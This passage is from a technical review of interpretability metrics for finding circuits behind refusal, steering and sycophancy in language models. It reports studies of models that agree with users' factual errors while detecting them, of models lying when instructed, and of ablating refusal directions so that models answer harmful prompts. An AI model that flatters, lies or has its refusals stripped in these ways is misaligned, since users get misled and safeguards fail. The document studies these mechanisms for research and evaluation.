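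Some of the remaining 71% is probably noise in the judge's scores. The human check was also weak, because the five raters were Keough and four people close to Keough, three of them family. The study did not measure logits, but a token pair for refusing and complying would have the same problem on prompts that give the model nothing to refuse.

### Steering sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu made the model sycophantic or not by changing its instructions, while the user's question stayed the same. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers, with higher numbers for more sycophancy. They calculated one direction from the model's state at the end of the prompt and another from its average state while it wrote the answer. They then steered the model on 300 questions and measured how much of the gap between the two instructions this closed:

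| Steering | Share of the judged gap closed |
|---|---|
| While the model reads the prompt | 54.5% |
| While it writes the answer | 21.0% |
| Both | 74.9% |

The steering during the answer began only after the model had chosen its first token, so a score read at that token would have recorded no effect, although the judge detected a change. The figures don't show that steering early is better in general, because the two interventions also used different directions and layers.

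A small circuit carries most of the steering effect. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered the model with the second direction, this time throughout the prompt and the answer, and looked for the later connections that passed on the effect. They used Cheng and colleagues' method, which compares two top tokens at each position in the answer. By this method, a circuit of 2,998 edges scored 91.6%. Full steering lowered judged sycophancy in the text from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through this circuit alone lowered it to 39.4, which is 98% of the full effect. A random circuit of the same size had almost no effect, so the circuit found by comparing tokens does matter for what the model writes.

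The circuits behind instructed sycophancy are much larger. To find them, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and with the non-sycophantic one, and compared the average log-probabilities of two stored answers, one sycophantic and one normal. The table below gives the score on this comparison and the judged sycophancy of the model's own answers.

| Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness on stored answers | Judged: whole model | Judged: circuit alone | Judged: circuit corrupted |
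|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,776 | 16.9% | 82.0 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 99,979 | 76.8% | 80.5 | 75.1 | 20.5 |

With the non-sycophantic instruction, the model scored 22.8 on the questions used for the larger circuit. That circuit therefore kept 91% of the judged gap, although it failed the usual 85% threshold on the stored answers. For refusal, a circuit with 71% faithfulness kept only 30% of the gap in written refusals. The two scores are in different units, and a single threshold evidently doesn't mean the same thing for both.

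### Is sycophancy broad, or only the contrast?

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also looked for the earlier connections that move the model's state along each direction. Here the score was the position along the direction, so no choice of tokens was involved. They required complete paths from the input to the direction:

| Direction | Edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 699 | 98.8% |
| Sycophancy, from the prompt | 16,451 | 101.3% |
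| Sycophancy, from the answer | 14,656 | 77.1% |

The last row is the largest circuit they tested for that direction. Without the requirement for complete paths, the 3,000 highest-ranked edges were enough to rebuild either sycophancy direction, but these included edges right next to the target. Whether a circuit counts as compact therefore depends partly on whether it has to include the paths that carried the information to the target.

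A badly chosen pair of tokens can't explain the difference between 699 and 16,451 edges. The first two rows are the fairest comparison available, because they involve the same layer and the same number of candidate edges. But the researchers corrupted the runs differently. For refusal, they removed the direction at every layer, while for sycophancy they replaced the model's position along the direction with its value from the run with the opposite instruction. The difference in edge count could come from the behaviour or from this difference in method.

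The circuits for instructed sycophancy involve an even broader contrast. An instruction to flatter can change the tone, length and content of an answer, and a circuit must account for all of these changes to reproduce the scores. Some of its edges may only carry information about the instruction, and a model that flatters without being told to may not need them.

Another test suggests that one direction is too narrow a description of this contrast. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu took the run with the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its state at layer 20, throughout the answer, with values from the other run:

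- Replacing only the position along the response direction removed 29.7% of the preference for the sycophantic stored answer.
- Replacing everything except that position removed 48.5%.
- Replacing the whole state removed 80.8%.

The direction therefore accounts for less than a third of the instruction's effect, and 37% of what the whole state at this layer can account for. This result is based on stored answers, not judged text. A model could become less likely to produce one stored piece of flattery and still flatter the user in other words.

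The contrast probably causes some of the breadth, but we can't tell from these experiments how much. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of contrast for both behaviours, for example by instructing the model to refuse or not to refuse. Researchers could also study a single form of sycophancy with closely matched prompts. Studies that do this have found smaller sets of components.

### The same words can be honest or dishonest

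Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may represent this as true and be making an honest mistake. Or it may represent Canberra as the capital and name Sydney because it was told to lie, because the user said it was Sydney, or because a character in a story would say so. Logit(Sydney) − Logit(Canberra) can be the same in every case, so a researcher studying deception also needs evidence of what the model represents as true. Even with that evidence, a wrong answer may have another cause. For example, refusal features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to pick wrong options under harm pressure.

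In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared three tasks in models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the second task, the model says whether a statement is true or false. In the third, which Pandey ran on seven models, the model is instructed to lie.

Pandey ranked attention heads without using a pair of tokens, by measuring how much each head's output changed between matched prompts, such as one where the user's answer was right and one where it was wrong. In 12 models, 40% to 87% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for judging whether statements are true. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong answers from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements only moved from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that models detect the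 user's error and agree anyway.

The overlap is good evidence that the two tasks share components, but it is weaker evidence about lying, because in the second task, which Pandey calls "factual lying", the model only labels statements that someone else has written. The third task does involve lying, but only on request. The tests of behaviour relied on true-or-false and agreement tokens, not on judged conversation. Preserved accuracy is also less impressive in Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% before and after the heads were disabled, the same as guessing would give if half the statements were true.

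The logit difference sometimes changed when the model's behaviour did not. Pandey disabled all the attention heads in Mistral-7B and restored the shared ones in order of importance. The logit difference rose from −1.43 to −0.87, but the model still agreed with none of the wrong answers. Qwen3-8B always agreed, so its agreement rate could not rise any further, although its logit difference could. The logit difference is useful here for finding heads with small effects, but a change in it does not show that the model's answer changed.

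When Pandey tested matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads were important, but the direction for agreeing was nearly at right angles to the direction for agreeing with factual errors. Disabling the heads had small effects, with opposite signs in different models. A circuit for agreeing with factual errors, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, may therefore explain little about flattery.

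Earlier research on lying also found small sets of heads. Pandey cites Campbell and colleagues, who used true-or-false questions to locate 46 heads in Llama 2 70B, and Huan and colleagues, who needed only 12 of 1,024 heads to reduce lying to the model's ordinary rate of false statements. Pandey didn't test a model that misleads someone over several turns without being told to, which is the case that matters most for safety.

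A simpler explanation for the rise in agreement from 28% to 81% is that disabling the heads might make Gemma more likely to say "yes" to anything. The steady true-or-false accuracy makes general damage less likely, but it doesn't rule out a preference for "yes", which need not affect a choice between "true" and "false". One could check whether the model also agrees more often when the user is right, or says "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

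### When steering shifts every yes-or-no answer

Experiments on introspection show why that check matters. Researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "trumpets", to a model's internal state and ask whether it detects an injected thought. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B this way and scored its answers by Logit(YES) − Logit(NO). After adjustment for the model's usual preference for "NO", it appeared to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy.

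They then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" With the strongest injection at the first layer, the logit difference rose by 3.19 on the introspection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes correlated at 0.999, and the average difference between them was about 0.01 logits. The logit difference had captured a general shift unrelated to introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports the same correlation, but it is a follow-up by members of the same team, not an independent replication.

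Injections in the later layers instead moved both kinds of question about 0.4 logits towards "NO". A loss of confidence would have moved the logit differences towards zero, so it can't explain the whole pattern. It might still contribute to the large shifts at the first layer, because the correct answer to every factual question was "NO". Questions whose correct answer is "YES" would distinguish a loss of confidence from a preference for "YES".

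Two other studies found little or no general preference for "yes". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions in Claude Opus 4.1. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 20 such questions on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B and found very little increase. These models are much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, which may explain the difference.

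Some of the bias may also come from how it was measured. Without an injection, Llama-3.1-8B's logit difference on the introspection question was −3.96. The strongest shift raised this to about −0.8, so on average the model still preferred "NO". A researcher who counted written answers could have missed most of a shift that was obvious in the logits. Counting answers is still a reasonable control for claims about what a model reports, if the model's default "no" is about equally firm on both kinds of question.

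Probabilities can hide a shift in the same way. A rise of 3 logits takes a probability of 50% to 95%, but it takes a probability of 0.01% only to 0.2%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injecting concept vectors changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often got wrong, and by up to 39.1 points on introspection questions. A general preference for "yes" could produce much of this pattern. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, but that doesn't rule out a preference caused by the concept vectors themselves.

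A better task is one where a general shift in logits can't improve the score. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one it was. Raising the logits of all ten numbers equally can't favour the right sentence. The model was correct up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only for injections in the early layers. So it does seem to detect something about the injections, which we couldn't tell from the yes-or-no score.

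Detecting something unusual is still different from detecting an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but its internal state was left unaltered. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. With only normal and injected trials, a model that could detect only that something was odd would have looked just as introspective as one that could detect injections.

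## What can be measured instead, and what does it cost?

Researchers can score far more than two tokens without running the model again. They can add up the probabilities of many possible openings, so that the score includes unusual wordings. They can also use KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary but doesn't distinguish a change of behaviour from a change of wording. Other scores use measurements from inside the model, or every word of a stored answer. These don't require researchers to guess how an answer begins, but they rely on other assumptions.

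The closest measure of a behaviour is the text the model generates when its output is unconstrained. This measure is too slow and too coarse for searching thousands of connections, so it is more useful for testing a circuit already found with a score that is faster to compute.

### Adding up many answers

Some tasks have too many right answers for any pair of tokens. Conmy and colleagues describe one from a 2023 study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Any number from 18 to 99 is a sensible ending, so the score adds up all 82 of them and subtracts the rest:

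$$m = \sum_{y > 17} p_y - \sum_{y \le 17} p_y$$

Moving probability from "18" to "19" doesn't change the probability difference, which is what the researchers want. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also uses a probability difference for tasks where the right and wrong answers aren't single tokens. But the score is the same whether right answers have 60% and wrong ones 20%, or right answers have 40% and wrong ones 0%, although in the second case the remaining 60% is on outputs that aren't valid years.

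Refusal log-odds avoid this by comparing the refusal openings with everything else. In terms of logits, with $R$ as the set of refusal openings,

$$\log\frac{P_R}{1-P_R} = \log\sum_{t \in R} e^{x_t} - \log\sum_{t \notin R} e^{x_t}$$

If each group contained only one token, this score would be the ordinary logit difference. With larger groups, adding the same amount to every logit still leaves the score unchanged, but a component no longer adds a fixed amount to the score, because its effect depends on which tokens are already likely. This makes the score harder to divide among components.

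The calculation needs no extra runs, but someone has to read enough answers to know which openings to include. Cheng and colleagues use the same log-odds to choose a steering vector, but they convert them to probabilities first, which limits how much an extreme value can count.

How researchers average such a score also matters. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method by Zhou and colleagues that removes one attention head and measures how far the probability of refusal falls on each harmful prompt, counting any rise as zero. A head that works against refusal therefore scores zero. A head whose removal lowers the probability by 10 points on half the prompts and raises it by 10 points on the other half scores 5, although its average effect is zero.

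### Refusing, complying and hedging again

In the earlier invented example, a patch made a model hedge instead of refuse, but the logit difference between refusing and complying stayed at 2. The table below splits the refusals between "I" and "Sorry" and adds two more patches, one that makes the model comply and one that only changes how it words its refusals.

| Invented numbers | Unpatched | Hedging patch | Compliance patch | Rewording patch |
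|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 80.5% | 10.9% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| "Sorry" | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 80.5% |
| "Sure" | 11.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% | 11.7% |
| Hedge | 1.6% | 86.7% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| **"I" minus "Sure"** | 1.9 | 1.9 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| **Refusal log-odds** | 1.9 | −2.0 | −2.5 | 1.9 |
| **Compliance log-odds** | −2.0 | −4.1 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| **KL from unpatched** | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The logit difference does not detect the hedging patch and wrongly registers the rewording patch as a move towards compliance. Refusal log-odds avoid both errors but fall by similar amounts for hedging and compliance, so the log-odds of complying are also needed to tell those two apart. KL divergence is the same for all three patches, so it detects a change but cannot identify which kind.

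Reporting separate totals for refusing, complying and everything else is similar to the three-answer format in psychophysics, where people can say they are undecided. In both cases, the researcher measures the third category directly instead of inferring it from the other two.

The third category means less for a model, though. A person who says "undecided" is reporting their own judgement, but a model's "everything else" includes hedges, refusals with unlisted openings, and nonsense. On the other hand, offering people a third answer changes their task, while calculating the three totals afterwards can't affect the model.

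### KL divergence as the target for a circuit

If $p_i$ is the whole model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the circuit's, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This measure is zero only when the circuit's output distribution is identical to the model's. The researcher doesn't have to specify an answer, and a circuit can't improve its score by giving the right answer more probability than the model does.

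Conmy and colleagues also tried to prevent this kind of overshoot by making their search algorithm, ACDC, match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but they found this unstable. When an early version of ACDC maximised the logit difference, the circuit's value varied between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run, so it could be below or above the model's. A search for a match would discard some components when the value was above the model's that it would keep when the value was below. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was "the least flawed of all metrics we tried".

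The results for the task about years show that adding up many answers doesn't solve the overshoot problem. When ACDC maximised the probability difference, it ranked the known circuit's connections slightly worse than chance (an area under the curve of 0.46, compared with 0.85 for KL divergence). The other two search methods did about equally well with either measure.

The main weakness of KL divergence is that it also counts changes irrelevant to the behaviour being studied, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. It can also favour the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of equally large circuits that four search methods had found in pretrained models. KL divergence favoured the worse circuit in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The difference in how well the two circuits match the model may often be small. In a separate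 test on pretrained models, the researchers made circuits by swapping some components of known circuits for others. When the ablation used activations from other prompts, the wrongly favoured circuit matched the model's answers 1 to 4 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit in the pair.

KL divergence is well suited to questions where every change in a model's predictions matters. Cheng and colleagues wanted a refusal direction whose removal would not affect harmless conversations, so they rejected any candidate that changed predictions on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of 0.1 or more.

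### Small effects and rounding errors

If a patch changes each logit by a small amount $\delta_i$, the divergence is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average change, weighted by probability. A component with a tenth of the effect on the logits therefore has a hundredth of the effect on the score. The slope is also exactly zero at the clean run, so plain EAP would give every connection a score of zero, and researchers need EAP-IG instead.

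Very small divergences are also hard to compute accurately. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked the scores that a standard circuit-finding library gives to connections in GPT-2. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%.

| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit numbers | True top 1,000 recovered, 32-bit | True top 1,000 recovered, 16-bit |
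|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| Years, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 70% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 38% |

In the usual 32-bit format, the errors affect only connections with scores below about a millionth. They can change which weak connections pass a low threshold but hardly affect the strongest ones. In 16-bit format, which saves memory, the errors can ruin the ranking of connections. Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated them by calculating the divergence directly from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities.

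Rounding can also turn a tiny probability into zero, which can make KL divergence infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports this for Pythia-160M and leaves KL divergence out of its main results, although its KL experiments led to similar conclusions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a study of written reasoning, found KL scores unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer. KL scores could be unstable for refusal too, because a model often gives more than 95% of the probability to a single opening.

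### A target inside the model

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that a score can also come from the model's internal state, such as how much attention a name mover pays to a name or how far the state lies along a chosen direction. For refusal, the second kind of score is

$$m = \hat r \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the internal state at some layer and $\hat r$ is a refusal direction of length 1. This score doesn't depend on wording, and the run can stop at that layer, so it costs less than a full run. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used such a target to find their circuit of 699 edges. But the score registers nothing that happens in later layers, and it is only as good as the direction.

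Cheng and colleagues' results show how much the choice of direction could matter. They found refusal vectors in three ways: subtracting group averages, training a vector to make the desired answers likely, and training one to make them likelier than undesired answers. All three vectors worked, but the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. At 0.10, a push along one vector changes the position along another by only a tenth as much. A researcher who used one vector as the target could therefore measure little effect from a component that moves the state along another.

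The vectors had similar effects on later layers. Their circuits shared about 90% or more of their edges, and a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others. So the choice of direction may matter less for finding what happens after the chosen layer than for finding what leads up to it.

A direction can also contain parts that matter much more for adding it than for subtracting it. In Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues kept just 9 of the 3,072 numbers in the vector from group averages and set the rest to zero. Subtracting this reduced vector still led to unsafe answers on 83% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 87% for the full vector. But adding the reduced vector hardly ever made the model refuse harmless requests, while adding the full vector nearly always did. A position along the full direction combines these two effects in one number.

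*CircuitSteer* chooses components without scoring any output. It links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if both are active on the same input and they point in similar directions, then keeps the links that are more common on prompts that show the behaviour. This requires only ordinary runs of the model. According to the paper, these criteria approximate causal influence but don't establish it, so researchers still have to test the features by intervening on them.

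### Comparing tokens at every position

Refusals and compliant answers usually differ in many words, not just the first. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare the steered and unsteered models' top tokens at every position where those tokens differ. For Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, they generated two answers to each prompt, one with steering and one without. They kept the prompts where steering changed a refusal into compliance or the reverse, then gave the steered answer, word by word, to both the steered and the unsteered model. The table shows the scores for the first few positions of an invented answer.

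| Text so far | Steered model's top token | Unsteered model's top token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | "Here" | "I" | Logit(Here) − Logit(I) |
| "Here" | "is" | "is" | Skipped |
| "Here is" | "a" | "why" | Logit(a) − Logit(why) |

They then used EAP-IG to estimate how much each edge contributed to the score at each remaining position, and averaged the estimates over positions and answers. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

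$$\text{effect} \approx (u_\text{steered} - u_\text{unsteered})\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where each slope comes from a run with the steering at $i$ tenths of its full strength. A model processes all positions of a stored answer at once, so this takes about ten runs per answer, however long the answer is. Cheng and colleagues also repeated the procedure with the unsteered answers, treating the unsteered model as the clean run.

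Recovering 85% of the effect required 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama, and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen, or about 8% to 11% of each model's edges. The remaining edges recovered almost nothing, and random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

Each comparison still involves only two tokens, so the score doesn't change if an edge makes hedging likely at a position where hedging isn't either model's top token. The method also skips positions where steering lowers a token's probability from 95% to 50% but leaves it as the top token. In Gemma, only about 40,000 of 154,000 positions remained.

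Long answers may also count for more than short ones. In Llama, 83 refusals of harmful requests supplied 592 positions, while the steered, compliant answers to the same requests supplied 7,029. If every position counts equally, the circuit mostly reflects what happens while the model is complying. This may not matter much in practice, because circuits found from only one type of answer also recovered most of the effect.

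The result is a circuit for steering, not for refusal in general. The two runs are identical until the layer where the steering begins, so the search can't find the earlier components that recognise a harmful request. A model that refuses without steering may also use different connections.

### Does a score over the whole vocabulary agree?

Cheng and colleagues were concerned that two tokens might not capture everything steering does, so they also tried a directional KL divergence. For a patched run with distribution $P'$, it is

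$$m = D_{\text{KL}}(P_\text{unsteered}\,\|\,P') - D_{\text{KL}}(P_\text{steered}\,\|\,P')$$

The directional score rises when a patch moves the model away from its unsteered predictions and towards its steered ones. An ordinary KL divergence from the unsteered run would also rise if the patch led to an unrelated answer. Circuits found with the directional score were about as faithful as those found with the logit difference.

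This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If we write out both divergences, the softmax sum for the patched run cancels, and the score becomes

$$m = \text{constant} + \sum_i \left(p_i^\text{steered} - p_i^\text{unsteered}\right) x'_i$$

where $x'_i$ is the patched run's logit for token $i$. This is a weighted logit difference. A token that is equally likely with and without steering has a weight of zero, so a patch that makes the model hedge may not change this score either. The directional score is a good check on whether the top two tokens are representative, but not on whether the model has moved to a third answer.

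*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes a broader option, which compares the intact and patched models' probabilities for whole sequences. For answers $y$ of $n$ tokens that the intact model writes, this divergence is a sum over positions:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<k})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid y_{<k})\big)\right]$$

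Here $y_{<k}$ is the text before position $k$, and the average is over the intact model's answers. A researcher can therefore estimate this quantity from stored answers, without generating new text for every patch. It would reflect a hedge at any position, but also every change of wording in the answer.

### Judging the circuit by itself

Patching one component at a time can make two interchangeable heads both seem unnecessary. ACDC reduces this problem by leaving earlier deletions in place as it tests each remaining component. After it deletes one of the two heads, the other becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but omits a head that could do the same job, and the order of the tests determines which head is kept.

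*MechRL* (2026) trains a program to choose which edges to remove. It scores each circuit with the usual faithfulness formula, using KL divergence as the score, which simplifies to

$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{circuit})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{all edges cut})}$$

If cutting every edge gives a divergence of 2.0 and the circuit gives 0.2, then $f$ is 90%.

The measure should compare the circuit with the model. Yu and colleagues instead sought as much of the behaviour as possible, and this led them to circuits that refused far more often than the models they came from.

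Even a good match can be misleading, because the circuit's components receive replaced activations from the rest of the model and may respond to them in ways they normally wouldn't. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* selected 100 pairs of circuits in which the score persistently favoured the worse one, then restored some of the intact model's signals, which reversed the preference in 96 pairs. This is strong evidence that the replaced activations contribute to such errors, but not that they cause the same share of errors elsewhere.

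The compute needed depends on how many tokens the circuit has to produce. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but it has roughly 32,000 edges, and ACDC tests them one by one. With 64 prompts, scoring only the first token takes about 2 million runs. If the circuit had to write 100 tokens per prompt in each test, ACDC would need about 200 million.

### Letting the model write

A researcher can also patch the model, let it write a full answer and have a person, a program or another model judge the text. The share of answers that show the behaviour replaces the logit difference in the patching formula. This method can detect the behaviour in any wording, including a refusal that comes late in the answer, provided the judge recognises it.

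*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) used this approach to study why models follow or break formatting instructions. The researchers patched one component in one layer while the model read the prompt, then let it write up to 4,096 tokens. They removed the reasoning from the output and used a program to check whether the final answer followed the instruction. Testing all the components on one data-centre GPU took from a few hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to about a day for larger ones. This is practical for a few dozen layers, but not for the 195,865 edges that Cheng and colleagues scored in Qwen.

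Judged text is also imprecise. With 64 prompts and a true refusal rate of 50%, the measured rate can easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction, and reducing that error to 3 points takes more than 1,000 prompts. For these reasons, judged text, like accuracy, is better for the final test of a circuit than for finding one.

The result also depends on how the model's answers are judged. For harmless requests, Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". For harmful requests, they used Llama Guard 2, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, because an answer can avoid every listed phrase and still contain nothing harmful. The two methods can disagree, for example when steering damages a model so badly that it writes nonsense. The phrase search counts nonsense as compliance, while a safety classifier will probably label it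 safe, which counts as a failure to get past the refusal. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how well the steered models predicted ordinary text, and found that steering made them moderately worse at it.

Researchers can use generated text to confirm a finding from a score that takes less compute. In Cheng and colleagues' circuits, almost none of the strongest edges led to the parts of attention heads that determine which earlier words the heads attend to. Freezing those parts while the steered models generated text changed the steering success rate by only 9% on average, compared with 64% when the researchers froze the information that the heads copy.

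### An order for the checks

The first three of these checks need only saved logits, so it makes sense to do them before generating any text:

1. **Look at each logit separately.** Check whether the patch raised the right answer or only lowered the wrong one. Use log-probabilities as well, because a general shift in the logits can look like a large effect, as it did in the 25-fold gap between scores in Pythia 1B.
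2. **Find out where the remaining probability went.** Add up the totals for refusing, complying and everything else. If the last total is large, read the most likely tokens in it to see whether the model is hedging, refusing in unlisted words or producing nonsense.
3. **Vary the tokens.** Replace "Sorry" with "I", then replace single tokens with sets. If an effect changes sign, it probably concerns wording. If the scores disagree about a finished circuit, repeat the search with a different score.
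4. **Confirm the result in free generation.** Compare the whole model, the circuit alone, the model with the circuit corrupted, and a random circuit of the same size, on both harmful and harmless requests. Have people read a sample of the answers to check the judge's labels.
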